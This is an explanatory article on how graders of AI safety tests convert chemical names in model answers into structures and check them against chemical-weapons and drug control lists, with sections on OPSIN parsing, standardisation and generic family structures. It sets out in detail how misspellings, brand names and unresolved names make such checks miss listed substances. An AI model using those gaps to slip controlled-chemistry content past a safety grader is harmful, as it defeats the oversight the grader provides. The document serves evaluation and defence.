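# Converting chemical names to structures when grading hazardous chemistry answers

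## From a written answer to a list check

Name-to-structure conversion turns a chemical's name into a machine-readable description of its molecule. Database curators use it to check their records, and evaluators of AI models need it when they test whether a model gives out hazardous chemistry. In such a test, the model answers a question in ordinary prose, and a second program, the grader, which often includes a language model, scores the answer. The grader has to identify the substances named in the answer and check whether any are on a control list, a legal or treaty list of substances that governments prohibit, license or require firms to declare.

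Safety tests already draw on such lists. *ChemSafetyBench* (2024), a set of chemistry questions for language models, covers more than 1,700 chemicals. Its sources include the Chemical Weapons Convention, the US Controlled Substances Act and the Japanese government's list of controlled substances, with harmless chemicals from school textbooks as a baseline. Searching the answers to such questions for the words printed on the lists misses some substances that are in the answers and reports others that are not.

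### Why a word search fails

Suppose aspirin were a controlled substance, listed only under the name "aspirin" and the registry number 50-78-2. A model could refer to it as "aspirin", "2-acetoxybenzoic acid", "Ecotrin" (a brand of coated aspirin tablets), "50-78-2" or, misspelled, "asprin". A chemist would recognise all five as the same substance, but a text search for the listed name and number would miss the chemical name, the brand name and the misspelling.

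Customs officers have the same trouble with export declarations. The Stimson Center's *The Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT) Proof-of-Concept* (2023) explains why an officer cannot just look up a declared chemical on the chemical-weapons lists. A chemical can have many synonyms, as well as variants, such as salts or versions with a heavier isotope, that each have their own name and registry number. Some list entries also cover a whole family of molecules defined by structure, so they cannot name every member. Adding synonyms to the lists helps with the first problem but much less with variants and families.

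False alarms are just as easy to produce. A search for "salicylic acid", an ingredient of wart treatments, also matches "acetylsalicylic acid", which is aspirin, a different molecule. Short names are worse. Akhondi, Hettne and colleagues (2015), in *Recognition of chemical entities*, matched chemical dictionaries against about 7,000 scientific abstracts. The word "In", which is also the symbol for indium, came up 32,367 times, and human annotators had marked 5 of those as chemical. "As", the symbol for arsenic, came up 7,087 times with 33 real cases. Blocking common words like these raised one dictionary's precision (the share of its hits that were real) from 28.3% to 77.7%, and lowered the share of real mentions it found by less than one percentage point. Missed synonyms are harder to fix than these crude false alarms, because nothing in the spelling of "Ecotrin" connects it to "aspirin".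 Both names refer to the same molecule, so the grader has to compare molecules.

### Kinds of name

Whether a program can work out the molecule depends on the kind of name it gets. A systematic name describes the structure by following rules, usually those of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC). In "2-acetoxybenzoic acid", "benzoic acid" means a ring of six carbon atoms with an acid group attached, "acetoxy" means a second group on the ring, and "2" means that this group is next to the acid. Anyone who knows the rules can draw the molecule from the name, and a program called a parser can apply the same rules automatically.

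A trivial name is a customary name that does not spell out the structure, such as "aspirin" or "chloroform", the example in LibreTexts' *Chemical Representations on Computer Part I*. Every chemist understands "chloroform", but the structure cannot be worked out from the word, so a computer needs the structure stored in advance. The same is true of a drug's generic name, which is the official non-proprietary name of the substance, and of a brand name, which is a seller's name for a product. *The CHEMDNER corpus of chemicals and drugs and its annotation principles* (Krallinger, Rabal and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a diabetes drug with the generic name troglitazone, the brand name Rezulin and a systematic name several times as long as either. Brand names are harder still because a product may contain more than one substance. Anacin, for instance, has been sold as a combination of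 aspirin and caffeine.

Code names are labels that companies and laboratories give to compounds under study, typically a few letters and a number. This form makes them fairly easy to spot, but their structures have to be looked up. Abbreviations such as ASA, for acetylsalicylic acid, also have to be looked up, often with some context, because the same letters can stand for other things.

The line between systematic and trivial names is less clear than these definitions suggest. "Acetylsalicylic acid" combines a systematic prefix with a trivial stem, and a parser can convert it only if its vocabulary includes the stem. Parsers do recognize some common trivial names. In USEtox's *OPSIN (Open Parser for Systematic IUPAC Nomenclature) Tutorial*, OPSIN, a free and widely used parser, converted "acetone", "toluene" and "water" as well as "2-acetoxybenzoic acid", but failed on "table salt" and "H2O".

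Krallinger and colleagues had chemists mark every mention of a chemical with an identifiable structure in 10,000 abstracts, 84,355 mentions in all. Trivial names made up 30.36% of the mentions, systematic names 22.69%, abbreviations 15.55%, formulas 14.26% and names of chemical families 14.15%. Parsers are built for systematic names, which were fewer than a quarter of the mentions. An AI model's answer to a lay question probably contains a higher proportion of trivial and brand names than a scientific abstract does.

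### Identifiers made for machines

Four identifiers recur in this work. Three of them derive from the structure, and the CAS number does not.

A SMILES string describes a molecule's atoms and bonds in a line of text. Letters stand for atoms, "=" for a double bond, parentheses for a branch, and a repeated digit marks the two atoms that close a ring. Most hydrogen atoms are implicit. In the USEtox tutorial, OPSIN's output for 2-acetoxybenzoic acid (aspirin) is C(C)(=O)OC1=C(C(=O)O)C=CC=C1. A program can rebuild the molecule from that string without a database. But a SMILES string can start from any atom, so CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O also represents aspirin, and comparing the two strings letter by letter would wrongly report two substances. Software avoids this by rewriting every SMILES string in one fixed order, the canonical form, before comparing them.

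The International Chemical Identifier (InChI) removes that freedom because a single published algorithm computes it from the structure. The identifier is built in layers, starting with the formula, then which atoms are joined to which, then finer detail such as their arrangement in space. Heller, McNaught and colleagues (2013), who include InChI's developers, estimate in *InChI* that converting an InChI back to a structure works more than 99% of the time.

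An InChI gets unwieldy for large molecules, so its developers added the InChIKey, a 27-character code computed from the InChI by a hash function. The hash is one-way, so no program can work out the molecule from a key such as aspirin's, BSYNRYMUTXBXSQ-UHFFFAOYSA-N. The key can only be looked up in a database that stores it with the structure. A grader can still use keys for a list check by computing one for each single substance on the list and comparing them directly with the answer's key. Equal keys mean the same structure, except in the very rare case where two different InChIs produce the same key. The first 14 characters encode only the skeleton, so a grader can compare just those to ignore differences in spatial arrangement. Keys don't work for a family entry, because it describes a type of structure and has no key.

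A CAS number is a registry number that the Chemical Abstracts Service assigns to a substance. The service assigns numbers in sequence, so they don't encode the structure, which always has to be looked up. The last digit helps detect typing errors. It should match the final digit of a sum calculated by multiplying the other digits, from right to left, by 1, 2, 3 and so on. For 50-78-2, the sum is 8 + 14 + 0 + 20 = 42, which ends in 2 as it should. This check catches many errors, but a number that passes may still belong to the wrong substance. LibreTexts gives the example of lactic acid, which has one CAS number for each of its two mirror-image forms and a third that may mean the mixture or an unspecified form. CAS numbers also change over time. Baskaran, Chirsir and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting Chemical Data in the Environmental Sciences*, found deleted numbers still in circulation alongside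 current ones, and they warn that Excel turns some CAS numbers into dates.

*ChemCrow* (2023) describes a language-model agent that plans and runs chemical syntheses. When a user asks for a synthesis, a safety check compares the molecule's CAS number with lists of chemical weapons and their precursors, and stops the agent if it finds a match. The comparison is trivial once the CAS number is known, but free prose seldom includes it. Identifiers of all kinds made up only 2.16% of the mentions that Krallinger and colleagues counted. A grader that relied on CAS numbers would therefore need an earlier step to supply them.

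### The four steps

The grader replaces the word search with four steps. It finds the chemical names in the answer, converts each to a structure, standardises the structure, and compares it with the list.

To find the names, a program has to mark where each one starts and stops, which is awkward when names contain commas, hyphens, brackets and spaces. Akhondi and colleagues combined dictionaries for trivial names, a rule-based recogniser for systematic names and letter-and-digit patterns for code names. On abstracts new to the system, it found 71.2% of the mentions, while the best competing system on the same task found 86%. Of the names Akhondi's system reported, 85.8% were correct. These programs predate today's language models, which a grader would now probably use for this step, so the percentages are a poor guide to current performance. They do show that a program can miss names before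 any conversion begins, and a missed name produces no error message.

Software can then convert the name in two ways, which LibreTexts calls translation and lookup. A parser translates a systematic name by applying naming rules, which works even for a molecule that nobody has recorded before. Lookup searches a database of synonyms and can return only what someone has entered. Language models can also write out a structure directly.

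Two sources may draw the same substance with different charges, or with a metal atom bonded in one drawing and separate in the other. Standardisation converts such variants to a common form. Müller (2025), in *How to crack a SMILES*, describes a typical routine that breaks bonds between metals and non-metals, puts charges and bond types into a standard pattern, neutralises the molecule where chemistry allows, and assigns the spatial arrangement. A grader may have to go further. To recognise aspirin in its salt sodium acetylsalicylate, for example, the program must also remove the sodium and restore the hydrogen atom that the sodium replaced. Whether it should do so depends on whether the list covers salts, which is a legal question.

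The comparison then checks whether the molecule is identical to a listed substance or, for family entries, fits the described pattern.

The Stimson Center's prototype for customs officers carried out this sequence from conversion onwards, and its tests in 2022 show that the harder steps come before the list check. Given a usable name or number, the prototype could quickly match a structure against eight sets of controls. It could not pick the relevant information out of a declaration form, and its conversion was weak enough that testers turned to outside databases such as PubChem. American University has since released a free web application by Stefano Costanzi, the chemist whose group built the prototype. It also translates names into structures and checks them against single entries and families, but its user types in the name, whereas a grader must extract the names from a written answer.

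### Five ways of writing aspirin

The table again uses the imaginary list entry "aspirin, 50-78-2". It applies when the parser and the database each work alone and any structure either one returns is then compared correctly.

| As written in the answer | Plain text search | Parser | Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| aspirin (trivial name) | Yes | Only if the word is in its vocabulary | Yes |
| 2-acetoxybenzoic acid (systematic name) | No | Yes | If it holds this form of the name |
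| Ecotrin (brand name) | No | No | If it holds the brand |
| 50-78-2 (CAS number) | Yes, because the list prints it | No | Yes |
| asprin (misspelling) | No | No | Only if it holds the misspelling or corrects spelling |

The database does well here because aspirin is among the best-documented substances. For an obscure compound, its column would be much emptier, while the parser's would hardly change. A database may miss even the systematic name, because "2-(acetyloxy)benzoic acid" is an equally correct way to write it and, as Baskaran and colleagues point out, an exact text match works only when query and record agree perfectly. The misspelling is the only form that none of the three can reliably catch.

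### What the errors do to a danger assessment

A false negative occurs when the grader misses a listed substance in an answer, which makes the tested model look safer than it is. A false positive occurs when the grader reports an unlisted substance as listed, which makes the model look more dangerous. These errors can offset each other in the total. Suppose 40 of 200 answers name a listed substance, and the grader catches 30 of them but also flags 6 of the other answers. It reports 36 dangerous answers (18%), close to the true figure of 40 (20%), even though 16 of its verdicts are wrong.

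Conversion errors also affect some models more than others. If one model usually writes generic names and another writes brand names, and the grader's database has few brand names, the second model will score as safer only because of the names it uses.

An unresolved name is one for which no converter returned an acceptable structure. Such names are common. *Automated Tariff Classification of Organic Chemicals Using Molecular Fingerprints* (2026) reports that some substances in a European customs inventory still had no structure after a script cleaned up the names and OPSIN processed them. If the grading program treats "no structure" as "not on the list", each listed substance among the unresolved names becomes a false negative that nobody notices. If it treats every unresolved name as suspect, a harmless substance with a misspelled name, such as a vitamin, counts as a hazard. It is safer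 to report unresolved names as a separate count or pass them to a chemist.

A conversion that returns the wrong molecule is harder to notice than one that fails. The USEtox tutorial gives OPSIN the name "2-phenylpropionic acid", with a comment that calls it a simplified name for ibuprofen. OPSIN returned the correct structure for that name, but ibuprofen has an additional four-carbon branch on its ring, so it is a different substance. If ibuprofen had been on the list, a grader would have compared the wrong molecule, found no match and recorded the answer as clean, with no unresolved name to prompt a second look.

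## How control lists define what they cover

A grader that has converted a name correctly still needs something to compare the structure with. Control lists legally cover more than the substances they name. An entry usually covers several forms of a substance, and a family entry can cover millions of molecules. Before a grader can use a list, someone has to turn its entries into structures and decide which differences between molecules to ignore.

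### Single substances and families

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty with 193 member states, has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. As Costanzi and Koblentz explain in a survey of control lists, Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no use except in weapons. Chemicals in Schedules 2 and 3 also have legitimate commercial uses, which are larger in scale for Schedule 3. Each schedule has one part for toxic chemicals and another for precursors, the ingredients for making them. Some entries name a single substance and give its CAS number, while others describe a family of chemicals that share a molecular skeleton but have different groups attached. Each entry gives one name and no synonyms.

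The Australia Group, an informal forum of 42 countries and the European Union that coordinates export controls, takes a simpler approach and includes only single substances in its *Chemical Weapons Precursors Control List*. The list keeps growing. Costanzi and Koblentz counted 65 entries, and Costanzi, Koblentz and Cupitt (2023) counted 89 in *Expanding the Australia Group's Chemical Weapons Precursors Control List*. The version of 1 October 2025 had 91, and the Australia Group (2026) announced further updates to its control lists in June.

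The two designs suit different users. The Convention's inspectors are trained chemists who can judge whether a molecule belongs to a family. Export and customs officers usually lack that training, so the Australia Group gives them names and numbers to look up, though each of its entries covers far less than a family entry does.

The lists also overlap. Of the 65 chemicals that Costanzi and Koblentz counted, 40 also fell under the Convention's schedules. Governments copy the international lists into national law and add to them, sometimes only for exports to one destination. For example, European Union rules on exports to Syria restrict some chemicals that industry uses widely, according to Costanzi Research, the website of Costanzi's group. Because "listed" alone means little, the grader should record which list matched, which version and, for national rules, which country.

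### Why names cannot capture a family

The first entry of Schedule 1 covers more than two million chemicals, according to Costanzi, Koblentz and Cupitt, and names only a few as examples. In a briefing for diplomats, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2016), which implements the treaty, gave a smaller figure of over 1.3 million for the first three entries combined. It also described one Schedule 2 family as "limited only by imagination". The two counts don't agree, but either would be too many chemicals to list by name.

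CAS numbers help no more than names do. The same briefing estimated that about 30,000 scheduled chemicals had a CAS number, but the Convention's annex lists only 55 CAS numbers, three of which belong to chemicals that are not scheduled. Searching for the other 52 would find fewer than one in 500 of the scheduled chemicals that have a CAS number.

A longer list of names covers more of a chemical family, but not all of it. The OPCW's database of scheduled chemicals, as the Stimson Center points out, lists the known members of each family one by one. But a family entry on a control list also covers molecules that nobody has made yet, which a database of known substances can't include. To test for those, a program needs the definition of the family.

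### Storing a family as a generic structure

Chemists write such a definition as a generic structure, often called a Markush structure after a chemist who received a US patent on dyes in 1924. Patent lawyers still use these structures to claim many related compounds at once. Part of the drawing is fixed, and placeholders such as R mark the parts that vary. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, distinguishes variation in which group sits at a position, where on the molecule it attaches, how often a unit repeats, and whether a whole class of groups is allowed.

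Suppose a control list had the entry "alkyl 2-hydroxybenzoates in which the alkyl group has up to 12 carbon atoms". These compounds are also called salicylates, and several are used in muscle rubs and sunscreens. Every molecule the entry covers has a ring of six carbon atoms, with a hydroxyl group (an oxygen and a hydrogen) and an ester group on neighboring carbons. The alkyl group at the end of the ester, written R, varies.

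Several of these tools use chemistry software from the company Chemaxon. In that software, the curator draws the fixed part with an R in it and defines R separately, marking where it connects. The definition can be a list of permitted groups or a rule. Chemaxon's *Homology groups in Markush structures* defines "alkyl" as a group with at least one carbon atom, no elements except carbon and hydrogen, only single bonds, and no ring bonds. The program checks whether a group satisfies the rule, so it doesn't need to list every group that does. According to Chemaxon's *Homology groups and Markush structures*, such a rule usually covers an infinite number of structures unless the definition limits the number of atoms.

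To test a molecule against the imaginary entry, a program first looks for the fixed part, atom by atom and bond by bond. If it finds the fixed part, it applies the alkyl rule to whatever is attached at R, then counts the carbon atoms. Finally, it checks that nothing else is attached to the ring, because this entry allows no other variation. The table shows the result for five everyday substances.

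| Substance | What the program finds | In the family? |
|---|---|---|
| Methyl salicylate (the main component of wintergreen oil) | Fixed part present; R has one carbon atom | Yes |
| Octisalate (a sunscreen ingredient) | Fixed part present; R is a branched chain of eight carbon atoms | Yes |
| Homosalate (a sunscreen ingredient) | Fixed part present; R has nine carbon atoms but contains a ring | No |
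| Magnesium salicylate (a painkiller) | A salt, with no ester group | No |
| Aspirin | An acetyl group on the oxygen of the hydroxyl, and no alkyl group at R | No |

A name search would work badly here because none of the five names contains the words of the entry. Searching for "salicylate" instead would find methyl salicylate but miss octisalate and wrongly report magnesium salicylate.

If the entry read "alkyl, including cycloalkyl", rings would be allowed and homosalate would be in the family. The curator who stores the family has to translate each legal term into a rule, and one mistake produces wrong verdicts for every molecule the rule affects. The curator should therefore test each stored family with molecules that fall just inside and just outside it.

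The example also shows how one entry can cover millions of molecules. There is one alkyl group with one carbon atom and there are four with four, but there are 3,057 with twelve, ignoring differences in spatial arrangement. The imaginary entry covers 5,174 molecules in all. If it also required an alkyl group in the same size range on the hydroxyl's oxygen, it would cover 5,174 × 5,174, or almost 27 million. Few of those molecules have a common name, and most have probably never been made.

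### Class-wide definitions in drug law

National drug schedules mostly name single substances, but they commonly also cover related forms of each one. The usual American wording adds the "salts, isomers, and salts of isomers" of a substance wherever such forms can exist. If ibuprofen were on such a schedule, the entry would also cover ibuprofen lysine (a salt), dexibuprofen (one of ibuprofen's two mirror-image forms) and the lysine salt of dexibuprofen. The word "isomers" can mean anything from mirror images to molecules whose atoms are connected in a different order, so a grader has to follow the legal definition in the country concerned.

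Some drug laws now also define whole families of substances. The U.S. Congress' *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) covers any substance that differs from fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid, by one or more of five kinds of structural change. The act made permanent a temporary control on this class that had been in place since February 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025).

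The act lets the attorney general publish a list of substances that fit the definition, but a substance that fits is controlled even if it is not on that list. A grader that loaded only the published names could therefore miss controlled substances. The act also excludes from the class any substance that another schedule expressly lists or that the attorney general has controlled separately. A grader that tests only the structure would place such a substance under the wrong entry. It has to test the structure first and then check for exceptions, which may appear as ordinary names elsewhere in the schedules.

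### Which differences to ignore

Ibuprofen lysine and ibuprofen have different structures, so an exact comparison doesn't match them even though the imaginary schedule covers both. Standardisation solves this by removing differences that have no legal effect. The program has to standardise both the list and the answer. Costanzi and colleagues standardised the structure a user entered and the structures in their database before comparing them.

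A common shortcut for salts is to keep only the largest component, which is sometimes the wrong one. In hydroxyzine pamoate, a medicine for anxiety and itching, the pamoate is larger than the hydroxyzine, so the shortcut would discard the active drug. Comparing every component with the list avoids this error. Hydrates such as caffeine monohydrate are easier, because the program only has to remove the water.

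An isotopic label is a heavier or lighter version of an atom that researchers substitute into a molecule, often to trace it through the body. Caffeine with a carbon-13 atom is still caffeine for most purposes, and a program can standardise it by replacing the label with ordinary carbon. Stereoisomers have the same atoms and bonds but a different arrangement in space. The program can make their written structures match by erasing the marks that record the arrangement.

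Erasing too much structural detail causes false positives. Carvone has two mirror-image forms, one that smells of spearmint and one that smells of caraway. If a list controlled only the spearmint form, a grader that ignored spatial arrangement would also report the caraway form. No single setting is right for every list, so each needs its own instructions.

For the chemical-weapons lists, those instructions are fairly clear. The Australia Group's technical note extends its entries to chemicals with the same structural formula, regardless of name or CAS number, and gives hydrates, isotopically labelled forms and all possible stereoisomers as examples. The *Munitions List* (2022) of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate arms exports, contains a similar rule. The Irish Statute Book's *Control of Exports (National military export control list) (Amendment) Regulations 2026*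 (2026) uses the same wording as the Wassenaar list.

The Convention's schedules were less clear, and in 2015 the head of the OPCW asked its scientific advisers how to treat labelled chemicals and stereoisomers. The OPCW Scientific Advisory Board's *Response to the Director-General's Request to the Scientific Advisory Board* (2016) recommended that every labelled form and stereoisomer belong to the same schedule as its parent chemical, whether or not it has its own CAS number. The main reasons were that these variants have nearly identical chemical properties and that too many are theoretically possible for the CAS numbers printed in the schedules to identify them all.

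The board had already warned in 2008 against giving CAS numbers any regulatory power. Its 2016 answer is advice on how to read the treaty and did not amend it. *Advice from the scientific advisory board*, by Timperley, Forman and colleagues, describes how that answer influenced a change to national licensing in one member state. A grader that follows the board's reading should ignore isotopic labels and spatial arrangement when it checks the Convention's schedules. It can do the same for the Australia Group's list, which has a note requiring this. Salts still need a separate decision for each list.

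### Tools for customs and industry

The best-documented software that checks structures this way is the Stimson Center's prototype, the Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT). Costanzi's group built it as a database in Instant JChem, a desktop program from Chemaxon. The database stores an exact structure for each single substance and a generic structure for each family.

Canada's defence research agency was the first to try the NCCT in the field. The Stimson Center's *The Nonproliferation Compliance Cheminformatics Tool (NCCT) Moves to Field Testing* describes how a Canadian response team ran the prototype on a laptop during CAPEX 2022, an exercise in which teams from Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States respond to simulated chemical and other emergencies. The team sent comments for a planned web version. The account includes no accuracy figures, so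 the exercise shows that responders could use the tool under pressure but gives little evidence of how often its answers were right.

Conversion was the prototype's weak point. It depended entirely on Instant JChem, which Costanzi, Koblentz and Cupitt found could not handle some names and some CAS numbers. Without a structure to test, the prototype could not check those chemicals against its stored families. Costanzi and colleagues called for a much more robust conversion engine and a database that also stores synonyms and the CAS numbers of known variants. They also recommended adding identifiers such as SMILES to the safety data sheets that accompany hazardous chemicals, so that officers could skip name conversion. A grader usually cannot do this, because an answer in prose rarely comes with a data sheet.

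Costanzi's 2026 web application, Chemical Match Finder for Chemical Weapons Control Lists (CMF-CW), covers the Convention's schedules, the Australia Group's list and the chemical section of the Wassenaar Arrangement's munitions list. American University describes it as original software with its own engine for handling structures, and it does not depend on Instant JChem. The university's announcement does not give a conversion rate, so it would be worth testing the tool on names with known structures before using it to check a grader's verdicts.

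Pharmaceutical companies needed similar software earlier, because a research collection can contain controlled drugs without anyone noticing. Costanzi and Koblentz trace the commercial products to a project by the Pistoia Alliance, an industry association, on regulated narcotic and psychotropic substances. Two of these products, Scitegrity's Controlled Substances Squared and Chemaxon's Compliance Checker, can handle families of chemicals.

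Scitegrity's *Identification of controlled substances* advertises weekly updates and screening for collections of millions of chemicals. Chemaxon's *Compliance Checker* accepts a drawing, a name or a file, and lets the user choose the countries whose laws apply. According to Chemaxon's *Compliance Checker User's Guide*, the results list each matching law in a separate row, with a link to the structure that produced the match. These vendor descriptions don't establish how many names the products convert correctly. The format of the results is still worth copying, because a grader that stores the matching entry and the structure behind it lets a chemist check a disputed verdict without repeating the whole analysis.

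### When the list itself is inconsistent

All these tools depend on curators knowing which structure each entry means. Usually they do, but the lists themselves can contain errors. Costanzi, Slavick and colleagues (2020), in *Lists of Chemical Warfare Agents and Precursors from International Nonproliferation Frameworks*, added structures to the lists of the Convention, the Australia Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement. In the process, they found a discrepancy in an entry for Agent Orange, the defoliant US forces sprayed in the Vietnam War.

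The entry is on the Wassenaar Arrangement's munitions list. According to a note by Costanzi Research, it names a free acid but gives the CAS number of the acid's butyl ester, which is a different molecule. This is like printing "salicylic acid" next to the number for methyl salicylate. A reader who knows what Agent Orange is might never notice the mistake, since the name and number both seem to refer to that familiar product.

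A program has no such background knowledge. It would compare answers with the acid if its developers built the reference structures from the names on the list, and with the ester if they used the CAS numbers. Two graders could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same answer without an error in either program or any conversion. The Wassenaar rule about structural formulas doesn't resolve this, because the entry's name and CAS number correspond to different formulas.

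Developers can find such cases by converting each entry's name and number to structures and comparing the two. Where the structures differ, someone has to find out which substance the list was meant to cover and record the decision. This is manageable for a list of 91 single substances. Family entries are harder to check, because many have no number to compare with.

### What a match does not show

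A match shows that a substance is on a list, but neither a match nor its absence determines whether the substance is a chemical weapon. As Costanzi and Koblentz point out, the Convention's definition of chemical weapons extends beyond the schedules. It covers all toxic chemicals and their precursors, except those intended for permitted purposes, as long as the types and quantities are consistent with those purposes. The schedules exist to support declarations and inspections.

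The definition therefore depends on purpose and quantity, which are not part of a molecule's structure. A Schedule 3 chemical in a factory may be legal, and an unscheduled toxic chemical is a weapon under the treaty if someone intends to poison people with it. Drug law can depend much more on the identity of the molecule. The American fentanyl law, for example, applies to a mixture that contains any quantity of a covered substance.

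In a safety test, an answer that explains how industry safely stores a scheduled chemical would match a control list, but an answer that encourages someone to misuse an unscheduled chemical would not. The grader therefore needs to judge separately what the answer helps a reader do, even when the list check finds no match.

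## Parsing systematic names by rule

Once a list is ready for comparison, the grader needs a structure for each name in the answer. If the name is systematic, a parser can build the structure by rule. *Extraction of chemical structures and reactions from the literature* (Lowe, 2012) describes a program by Garfield that was calculating molecular formulas from simple names in 1962. It counted three carbon atoms for "prop" and a double bond for "ene", then worked out the number of hydrogen atoms, so "propene" gave C3H6. Modern parsers return the whole structure instead of just the formula.

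A parser turns different correct names for a substance into the same structure. *Communication and re-use of chemical information in bioscience* gives 2-hydroxytoluene, 2-methylphenol and 1-hydroxy-2-methylbenzene as three names for one substance. A parser also works without a record of the molecule, so the *OPSIN* page in IUPAC's guide to chemical data suggests the OPSIN program for compounds too uncommon to appear in general databases.

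OPSIN began as part of a University of Cambridge program for finding chemistry in text. Daniel Lowe took it over in 2008 as a doctoral student and rewrote most of it, and his thesis describes version 1.2.0 in detail. EMBL-EBI, the European Bioinformatics Institute, has since taken over the website from Cambridge and reports more than 14,000 visitors a month. The site runs version 2.9.0. EMBL-EBI's *OPSIN* page recommends a local installation for converting many names, which also lets a grader's developers keep the same version throughout a test.

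### Splitting a name into tokens

OPSIN first standardizes the text, including Greek letters, prime marks and spellings such as "sulphuric", which it changes to "sulfuric". It then splits the name into tokens, the smallest pieces that carry meaning. This is harder than splitting a sentence into words because chemical names have few spaces between tokens.

The systematic name of rubbing alcohol, "propan-2-ol", should be split into "prop" (three carbons), "an" (single bonds only), "2-" (position 2) and "ol" (an alcohol group). The hyphen after "an" has no meaning. But "propa" and "n-" are also tokens, the second from names such as "n-butane", so the vocabulary alone would allow "propa", "n-", "2-", "ol". An early version of OPSIN generated every split that its vocabulary allowed. A long name with ten places that can each be split in two ways would have 1,024 splits.

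Lowe's version avoids this with a grammar. Every token belongs to one of 123 classes, such as position numbers, multipliers ("di", "tri") or suffixes, and the grammar determines which classes may come next. It is a regular grammar, the simplest standard type, so the allowed next tokens depend only on the current state. Written as one pattern, it is 251,224 characters long. Software compiles it into a network of 10,747 states, which OPSIN moves through as it reads the name. At each state, OPSIN tries only the allowed tokens and abandons any path where none of them match. For "propan-2-ol", only the correct path reaches a permitted end.

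A regular grammar cannot keep track of brackets nested to arbitrary depth, so OPSIN pairs them up after parsing and rejects any parse with an unmatched bracket.

The surviving tokens become an XML parse tree, a nested outline with a label on each part. The top level holds the words of the name, which are not always divided at the spaces. "Acetic acid" counts as one word because the program cannot interpret "acid" on its own, whereas "ethyl acetate" counts as two. The level below holds the groups in each word, each with its own position numbers and suffixes. Most names produce only one tree. If a name produces several, later steps choose between them.

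### Aspirin, token by token

In slightly simplified form, "2-acetyloxybenzoic acid" splits into six tokens.

| Token | Type | Contribution to the molecule |
|---|---|---|
| 2- | Position number | Places the next group at position 2 of the ring |
| acet | Stem of acetic acid | Two carbon atoms, one of them with a double-bonded oxygen |
| yl | Suffix | Leaves a free bond on the carbon that carries the oxygen |
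| oxy | Linking group | One oxygen atom with two free bonds |
| benz | Stem of benzoic acid | A ring of six carbon atoms |
| oic acid | Suffix | An acid group, attached at position 1 of the ring |

OPSIN stores the structure of each basic group as a SMILES string and turns it into a table of atoms and bonds. It then applies the suffixes. A suffix's effect depends on the stem, so OPSIN looks up the combination of stem and suffix in a file of rules. After "acet", the suffix "yl" gives an acetyl group, CH3–C(=O)–, which keeps acetic acid's double-bonded oxygen. After "eth", it only leaves a free bond at the end of a two-carbon chain.

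OPSIN now has three fragments: acetyl, oxy, and benzoic acid. It first joins acetyl to oxy at their free bonds, which makes acetyloxy, CH3–C(=O)–O–. Lowe calls this an additive operation because no atoms are lost. OPSIN then performs a substitutive operation, in which it finds position 2 on the ring, removes the hydrogen there, and attaches the acetyloxy group in its place.

OPSIN joins neighbouring linking groups before it handles substitution. In "methylsulfonylcyclohexane", this puts the methyl group on the sulfonyl group, where it belongs, without any need for brackets. If OPSIN started with substitution, it could just as well put the methyl on the cyclohexane ring.

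So far, OPSIN has only marked which ring atoms can take part in double bonds. It now places three alternating double bonds around aspirin's ring and checks that no atom has more bonds than it can form. The resulting structure has nine carbon atoms (two from acetyl, six from the ring and one from the acid), eight hydrogens and four oxygens, which matches aspirin's formula, C9H8O4.

The finished structure matches the one OPSIN returned for "2-acetoxybenzoic acid" in the USEtox tutorial, even though the names differ. OPSIN can write it as SMILES, InChI or InChIKey. It offers two kinds of InChI, and a grader should use the standard kind for both the answer and the list. The other kind has an extra layer that distinguishes tautomers, forms of a molecule that differ in where a hydrogen atom sits, so what most chemists consider one substance can have more than one InChI of this kind.

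OPSIN also accepts the inverted names used by the Chemical Abstracts Service, which put the main part first so that related compounds sit together in an index. Aspirin, for example, is "Benzoic acid, 2-(acetyloxy)-". When OPSIN finds a comma followed by a space, it tries to put the name back into the usual order before parsing it.

### Missing brackets, numbers and spaces

The aspirin name has only one sensible reading, but many names that chemists write have more than one. Lowe tuned OPSIN to return the structure that people most likely mean, assuming that the writer had a particular molecule in mind.

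Some names can be split in more than one way. "Tetradecyl" could mean one chain of fourteen carbon atoms ("tetradec" plus "yl") or four chains of ten ("tetra", "dec", "yl"). IUPAC's rules reserve "tetrakis(decyl)" for the four chains, so OPSIN reads "tetradecyl" as the single long chain unless four position numbers come directly before "tetra".

Missing brackets cause similar trouble. "Hydroxymethylbenzene" could describe a benzene ring with separate hydroxyl and methyl groups, which would be one of three cresols, depending on where the groups are. It could also describe a ring with a single hydroxymethyl group, which is benzyl alcohol, a common preservative in cosmetics. Lowe's rule is to add brackets where this leaves only one possible structure, so OPSIN should read the name as "(hydroxymethyl)benzene" and return benzyl alcohol.

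A missing space can also change the molecule. Ethyl acetate is a solvent in nail polish remover, but "ethylacetate", read strictly, is an acetate with an ethyl group attached to its carbon chain, which is a form of butanoate. Hardly anyone would name butanoate that way, and Lowe found that the strict rule gave the wrong result in the patents he examined. OPSIN therefore treats the name as if the space were there.

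If a name leaves out a position number, there may be no good way to guess it. "Acetyloxybenzoic acid" fits three molecules, with the acetyloxy group at position 2, 3 or 4, and only the 2-position molecule is aspirin. A program that guesses the position will sometimes wrongly report aspirin and sometimes miss it.

Salt names often omit how many of each ion there are, so OPSIN assumes that the whole substance is electrically neutral. For "magnesium chloride", it gives magnesium its usual charge of 2+ and adds a second chloride to balance it. For "caffeine citrate", it treats the citrate as neutral citric acid, because caffeine has no charge to balance.

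### Fused rings and spatial arrangement

Fused rings share a bond, and their names are among the hardest to convert. The systematic name of riboflavin (vitamin B2) ends in "benzo[g]pteridine-2,4-dione". Pteridine has two fused rings whose bonds are lettered in order, so "[g]" means a benzene ring shares the seventh bond.

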